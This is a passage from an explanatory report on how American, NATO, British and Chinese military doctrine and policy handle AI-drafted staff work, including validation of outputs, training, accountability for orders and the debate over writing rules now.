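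Officers at Fort Polk recommend naming a person to check each type of document. This makes sense, but the evidence for it is practical experience, not a controlled trial. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo, calls more generally for meaningful human accountability. The Patriot cases show that a person who only confirms the machine's answer adds little protection. The person checking needs time, a source other than the software, and the authority to delay an order.

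A headquarters can test its validators by planting errors in practice documents. If it plants 20 and a validator finds 15, about a quarter of similar errors would probably get through. The planted errors should include omissions, which are harder to spot than false statements.

Wilcox and Metcalf also want training on failures, and Lyell and Coiera's finding about aids whose accuracy varied indirectly supports this. But training that showed only failures could teach officers to ignore good advice, so they need to see correct outputs too. Exercises have to contain more errors than normal to give officers practice in finding them, so officers also need to learn how often the system really fails.

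A short course, such as a two-hour introduction to AI, might increase trust more than understanding, since people with a moderate background in AI were the most willing to change their answers in Horowitz and Kahn's survey. CSET recommends thorough training, with examinations for people who use AI in lethal operations and regular certification for their units. It also wants units to appoint a responsible AI officer who records the system's faults and users' mistakes. A staff could use these records to judge how reliable the software is, rather than relying on a general impression.

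Practice without the tools has the least direct evidence behind it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe the concern, raised after the crash of Air France Flight 447, that automation had eroded pilots' ability to fly without it. Working by hand should protect staff officers' skills too, but it may not make them more suspicious of wrong answers when they use the software again. A headquarters could test this by having half its sections do one task by hand each week for several months, then giving every section the same AI draft with planted errors and counting how many each catches.

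## What do doctrine and official policy say about AI in staff work?

The Pentagon has ordered its forces to adopt AI quickly but has published much less about how staffs should use it. American headquarters mostly have to write their own rules if they want named people to check AI output, records of errors, or regular practice working without AI. The existing guidance is spread across several kinds of text that differ widely in authority.

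| Kind of text | Example | How far it binds a staff |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI memorandum of 9 January 2026 | Everyone under the Secretary must comply |
| Doctrine | The Army's manuals on command and planning | Agreed guidance, which leaves room for a commander's judgement |
| Doctrine note | The Air Force's 2025 note on AI | Advice published ahead of a full manual |
| Concept | The Army's 2021 concept for command and control in 2028 | None; it helps developers decide what a future force will need |
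| Officers' articles | The Fort Polk brigade's account of its three orders | None, though they often describe a new practice first |

Since January 2019, American joint doctrine has been "official advice", and the commander's judgement is paramount in all situations, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library*. Under earlier joint manuals, commanders were to follow doctrine unless exceptional circumstances dictated otherwise. A commander could therefore still send out an unchecked AI draft despite a new joint chapter advising against it, unless a higher headquarters directly ordered otherwise.

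### What American manuals cover

*Mission Command* (ADP 6-0, 2019), the U.S. Army's basic manual on command, makes commanders responsible for command and control, with staffs and systems to support them. The Army issued it before LLMs were in general use, and its table of contents lists no section on AI.

Some of the manual's older principles apply to AI drafts anyway. It reprints a rule from the Army's 1905 regulations that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate". The effort of writing a long order by hand used to discourage headquarters from breaking this rule. In a few seconds, an LLM can add a paragraph on how each company should cross a river, so a division that uses one has to enforce the rule deliberately.

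The U.S. Army's *Planning and Orders Production* (FM 5-0, 2022) contains the seven-step planning process. In April 2026 the three Fort Polk officers wrote for the Modern War Institute that this manual "will eventually require a chapter on AI-enabled staff processes", which implies that it had no such chapter then. There is no public sign that the Army has added one since.

The rules for commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs) also appear unchanged. A 2026 reading list from the National Defense University still dates the Joint Staff's paper on CCIRs to January 2020, although the Joint Staff revised its papers on authorities and on the chief of staff's role in May 2026. The Congressional Research Service (2026) also describes joint intelligence doctrine in familiar terms, with six kinds of activity, from planning and direction to evaluation and feedback, and collection managers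 who match sensors to specific requirements. AI could help with all six activities but is not listed as a separate one.

This evidence is indirect, and outsiders cannot rule out a newer edition because the Joint Chiefs keep the full list of joint publications on a site that requires a military access card. According to public documents, software may suggest a priority intelligence requirement (PIR), but only the commander can approve it.

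The Air Force published Doctrine Note 25-1 in April 2025 to guide the use of AI across its core missions, as JBSA News' *Air Force releases new doctrine note on artificial intelligence* (2025) reports. According to CDO Magazine's *US Air Force Outlines AI Role in Air Operations in New Doctrine* (2025), the note identifies gaps in existing guidance and gives commanders emerging best practices.

The Army has used the same kind of document for a related problem. *ADN 1-26 Evolving the Command Post to Employ C2 Nodes* (Stenson, 2026) summarizes a doctrine note on replacing one large command post with several smaller ones that are harder to find and destroy. Units are supposed to revise their standing procedures, build standard equipment sets and train for the change. The summary does not mention AI, although a staff spread over several sites would depend heavily on shared data. The Army could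 publish a similar note on AI-drafted orders without first rewriting FM 5-0.

The Army's 2021 concept, subtitled *Pursuing Decision Dominance*, goes further than its manuals. It came from Army Futures Command, which was then responsible for modernisation. Decision dominance means that a commander can sense, understand, decide and act faster and more effectively than the enemy, and the concept treats AI as one way to achieve this. The concept has less authority than the manuals. It can justify buying a system such as Next Generation Command and Control, but it cannot change who approves a commander's critical information requirement (CCIR).

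### The memorandum of 9 January 2026

Hegseth's memorandum, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy, is mainly about speed. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Several of his orders affect headquarters staffs:

- Data catalogues: the services and other parts of the department had 30 days to hand over lists of their data and of how to get access to it. A memorandum of May 2021 had already required such catalogues.
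- Data release: the Pentagon's AI office may order the release of any of the department's data to cleared users with a valid purpose, within security guidelines. Anyone who refuses a request from the office has seven days to justify it to the under secretary for research and engineering, who can overrule the refusal or take it to the deputy secretary.
- AI leads: each service chief and combatant commander had 30 days to name an AI integration lead, who develops AI tools and ways of fighting together.
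- New models: the AI office has to arrange for users to get the latest models within 30 days of public release.
- Waivers: a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement that is not set by law.
- Exercises: the Pentagon's cost assessment office reviews the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco found that the main obstacle was getting access to units' data, and they think top-level support for removing that obstacle has never been stronger. The data orders address it, but a seven-day deadline helps only a headquarters that asks well before a battle. At the river, the division would need the depot's fuel data before the enemy brigade moved. Hegseth also set no standard for how recent or accurate the data must be.

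Access had improved only partly by the autumn. In September the Pentagon had still not connected its logistics data. In November a research team writing in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, compared the permissions around Army data to "moats and drawbridges". The team did its research during the 2025–26 academic year, so its complaint may partly predate the memorandum.

Replacing models every month makes validation harder. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote three full orders in an exercise. A brigade that did the same but held only a few exercises a year might check no more than three orders from one model before getting the next. Its record of the old model's faults would be a poor guide to the new one. A staff could partly solve this by keeping a fixed set of practice documents with known errors and testing each new model on them before using it.

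The order on exercises could also discourage units from practising without AI, because an exercise run entirely by hand might now trigger a funding review. The Fort Polk officers, however, want staffs to assume their connection will fail and to rehearse planning without the tools. A headquarters could satisfy both demands by starting an exercise with AI and cutting the connection halfway through, which is also closer to what an enemy would do.

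Hegseth wants future funding to depend mainly on how much people use each AI system and how it affects missions. Usage is easy to count, and a staff can raise it by producing summaries nobody needs. The effect on missions would be a better guide, but no published trial has measured whether AI improved a commander's decisions.

The memorandum contains no rule on CCIRs, on checking AI-drafted staff work or on recording who approved it. Hegseth used it to give officials in Washington more power over data and waivers, but he did not transfer any of a commander's decisions to software. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, interpret the Pentagon's wider drive to adopt AI as a change in who holds decision-making authority, which is a broader claim than the memorandum's text supports.

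### NATO, Britain and China

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations (AJP-3)* is the alliance's main guidance on preparing, running and assessing joint operations. The *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2019) covers planning, mainly at the level between national strategy and individual battles. NATO issued a new edition in June 2026, and the public notice does not mention AI. As in American doctrine, the commander directs the work and makes the decisions, while the staff provides information and plans the operation. NATO headquarters also use commander's critical information requirements (CCIRs), which the commander sets with the staff's help.

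NATO's policy on AI is separate from its planning doctrine. In NATO's 2021 AI strategy, the allies committed to principles of responsible use, including clear human responsibility and systems whose workings people can trace and explain. These principles would support a rule that a named person must check every AI-drafted order, but they do not specify who that person should be or how long the check should take.

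Britain largely uses NATO's doctrine. It publishes the operations volume with national additions and plans to do the same for the new edition of the planning volume. The UK Ministry of Defence's own intelligence doctrine, *Intelligence, Counter-intelligence and Security Support to Joint Operations (JDP 2-00)*, describes an intelligence cycle that begins with the commander's direction, so a British commander sets the questions much as an American one does.

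JSP 936, a British directive of 2024, sets rules for developing and using AI responsibly across defence, but it is not a planning manual. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Developing command and control now and into the future* (2025) is a concept note meant to influence how the armed forces operate and what they develop. One aim is to stop different parts of defence from building incompatible command systems. Hegseth, by contrast, prefers competition among small teams to central planning. Competition may produce better tools sooner, but compatible systems make it more likely that one headquarters can pass a fuel figure to another.

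China is much harder to compare because the text of its main joint operations doctrine, a trial outline that took effect in November 2020, is not public. A Chinese commander shares authority with a political commissar, and the unit's Communist Party committee makes major decisions collectively, although the commander can act alone in an emergency. In principle, an AI system that presents options in seconds might therefore have to inform a committee as well as one person. No public Chinese text shows whether the commander, the committee or the staff approves the list of information requirements.

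Chinese officers write openly about American systems. 中国军网's *美军以Maven系统推动智能转型* (roughly, "The US military uses Maven to drive its intelligent transformation") is an October 2026 article by Zhang Xiaojun and Li Lin from the Chinese armed forces' newspaper. They credit Maven with breaking down barriers between the services' data and greatly shortening intelligence analysis. They also warn that, at a high tempo, its output could overload commanders and make their decisions less efficient. They list other weaknesses, including jamming, camouflage, the security risk of storing secret data in one place, and allied laws that restrict data sharing.

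American officers have much the same worries. But Zhang and Li were assessing a rival's system for a Chinese military audience, so their article is weak evidence of how Chinese staffs use AI and no evidence of the rules they follow.

### Who answers for an AI-drafted order

In American practice, the commander is responsible for an order no matter who or what drafted it. The Fort Polk officers treat this responsibility as part of command, not as the result of a specific ban on AI. They propose that each unit's procedures bar AI from authoring the commander's intent, the choice of main operation, or any document that needs the commander's approval unless a person has explicitly validated it.

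An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional forum, takes a similar view of responsibility. It imagines a battlegroup commander with a personal AI adviser called Niner+. The adviser is another member of the team, and the commander remains morally, ethically and legally responsible. The article also raises a problem that no unit procedure seems to cover: if the commander is killed, the successor inherits an adviser that has learned for years from someone else. A new commander who instinctively defers to it would make few of the decisions for which they are still responsible.

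The staff's duties to the commander are a separate question from the commander's own responsibility. Suppose an AI draft swaps Phase Line Oak with the line behind it, nobody notices, and two battalions fire on each other. The commander is responsible for the order, but investigators would also want to know whether the plans officer had asked for a check, whether the named checker had time to do it, and whether the model or a person had introduced the mistake. They could find out only if the headquarters had kept the AI's draft, the documents the model used, the model's version and the name of each person who changed or approved the text.

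The Fort Polk officers recommend version control and named checkers, which would supply part of such a record. They do not mention recording the model's version or the documents it used, which matter more if the model changes every month. They also cite the Pentagon's framework for responsible AI, under which people stay accountable and AI systems must be traceable, reliable and governable. Hegseth has ordered the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memorandum, so it is unclear how much of that framework will survive unchanged.

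A record of sources is useful only if people can tell which sources have authority. When the Army War College team tested leading LLMs, the models mixed doctrine with commentary. This is especially risky for CCIRs, because much of the practical advice about them comes from articles. An officer who asked an LLM how many decision points a PIR must support might be told "at least one" as if it were an Army rule, when it is a recommendation from Bolton and Prescott.

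The team proposes a system it calls axiomatic AI, which would use formal logic to retrieve facts only from trusted sources, such as manuals, logistics databases and the unit's own map of the battle. The system would make answers easier to trace, but the team reports no trial of it. The team notes that Next Generation Command and Control, where it hopes to test the idea, currently concentrates on targeting, not planning.

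Training has mostly grown out of courses and experiments. Small Wars Journal described students at the Army's staff college building agents for mission analysis, and the War College team came from a programme in AI literacy. The Fort Polk officers want to make checking AI output and knowing its typical failures part of the core curriculum, from the courses for captains to the one for officers about to take command. Hegseth's memorandum required plans for hiring and developing AI talent within 60 days, but it set no standard that a staff officer must meet before approving an AI draft.

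### Whether to write the rules now

Practice is already ahead of the published manuals. None of the Agent Network, European Command's digital matrix and the Marine Corps's structured situation reports required a new edition of a planning manual. The U.S. Department of War has promised testing and oversight for the Agent Network but has not published a procedure for the staffs that use it. The Marine Corps's order is binding but covers only one routine document.

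The Fort Polk officers argue for early rules because they think a brigade that adopts AI without version control and named checkers is worse off than one that does not adopt it at all. They want limits set before a crisis, and they do not think the Army should wait through a decade of practice before writing down the lessons. Common rules would also help when a brigade moves to a new division. If one headquarters marks AI-drafted paragraphs and the other does not, officers may wrongly assume that unmarked text came from a person.

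Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare*, which is separate from the similarly titled CSIS study, also calls for more authoritative joint doctrine. The company would benefit from manuals written for staffs that have AI, but the paper's argument that tools, training and command relationships should change together is reasonable.

The case for waiting to write doctrine is that nobody can describe good practice before units have developed it. The Army took this approach with drones. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* quotes Richard Creed, who directs the Army's doctrine writers, as saying that most of the past year's effort had gone into "fielding systems and learning to use them". Doctrine followed as units gained experience. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco similarly want AI decision-support systems in command centres during real operations,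 partly so that users can work out best practice. A reader commenting on the article in The Cove asks the Australian forces to stop spending years on policy and start using AI for low-risk jobs such as minutes and situation reports.

Doctrine takes less time to write than it used to, which weakens the case for waiting. The U.S. Army's *Army adapts doctrine force-wide, integrating drone lessons to achieve ‘drone dominance’* describes continuous updates at every level, from individual soldiers' tasks to the main intelligence manual. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) reports that doctrine writers have also begun using generative AI. They started by finding out what the tools could do and who on the team had experience with AI, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *Army Doctrine Writers Embrace AI to Speed Knowledge to the Force*. Their drafts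 will need the same checks as a brigade's, because a mistake in a manual reaches every unit that uses it.

The two sides are partly arguing about different kinds of rule. Advice on how to prompt a model, or on which planning tasks it does well, can go out of date within months, so it belongs in doctrine notes and unit procedures that are easy to replace. Rules about who approves a PIR, who checks an order and what records the headquarters keeps do not depend on the model. The Army could publish those now, and the reversed phase lines at Fort Polk are a good reason to.
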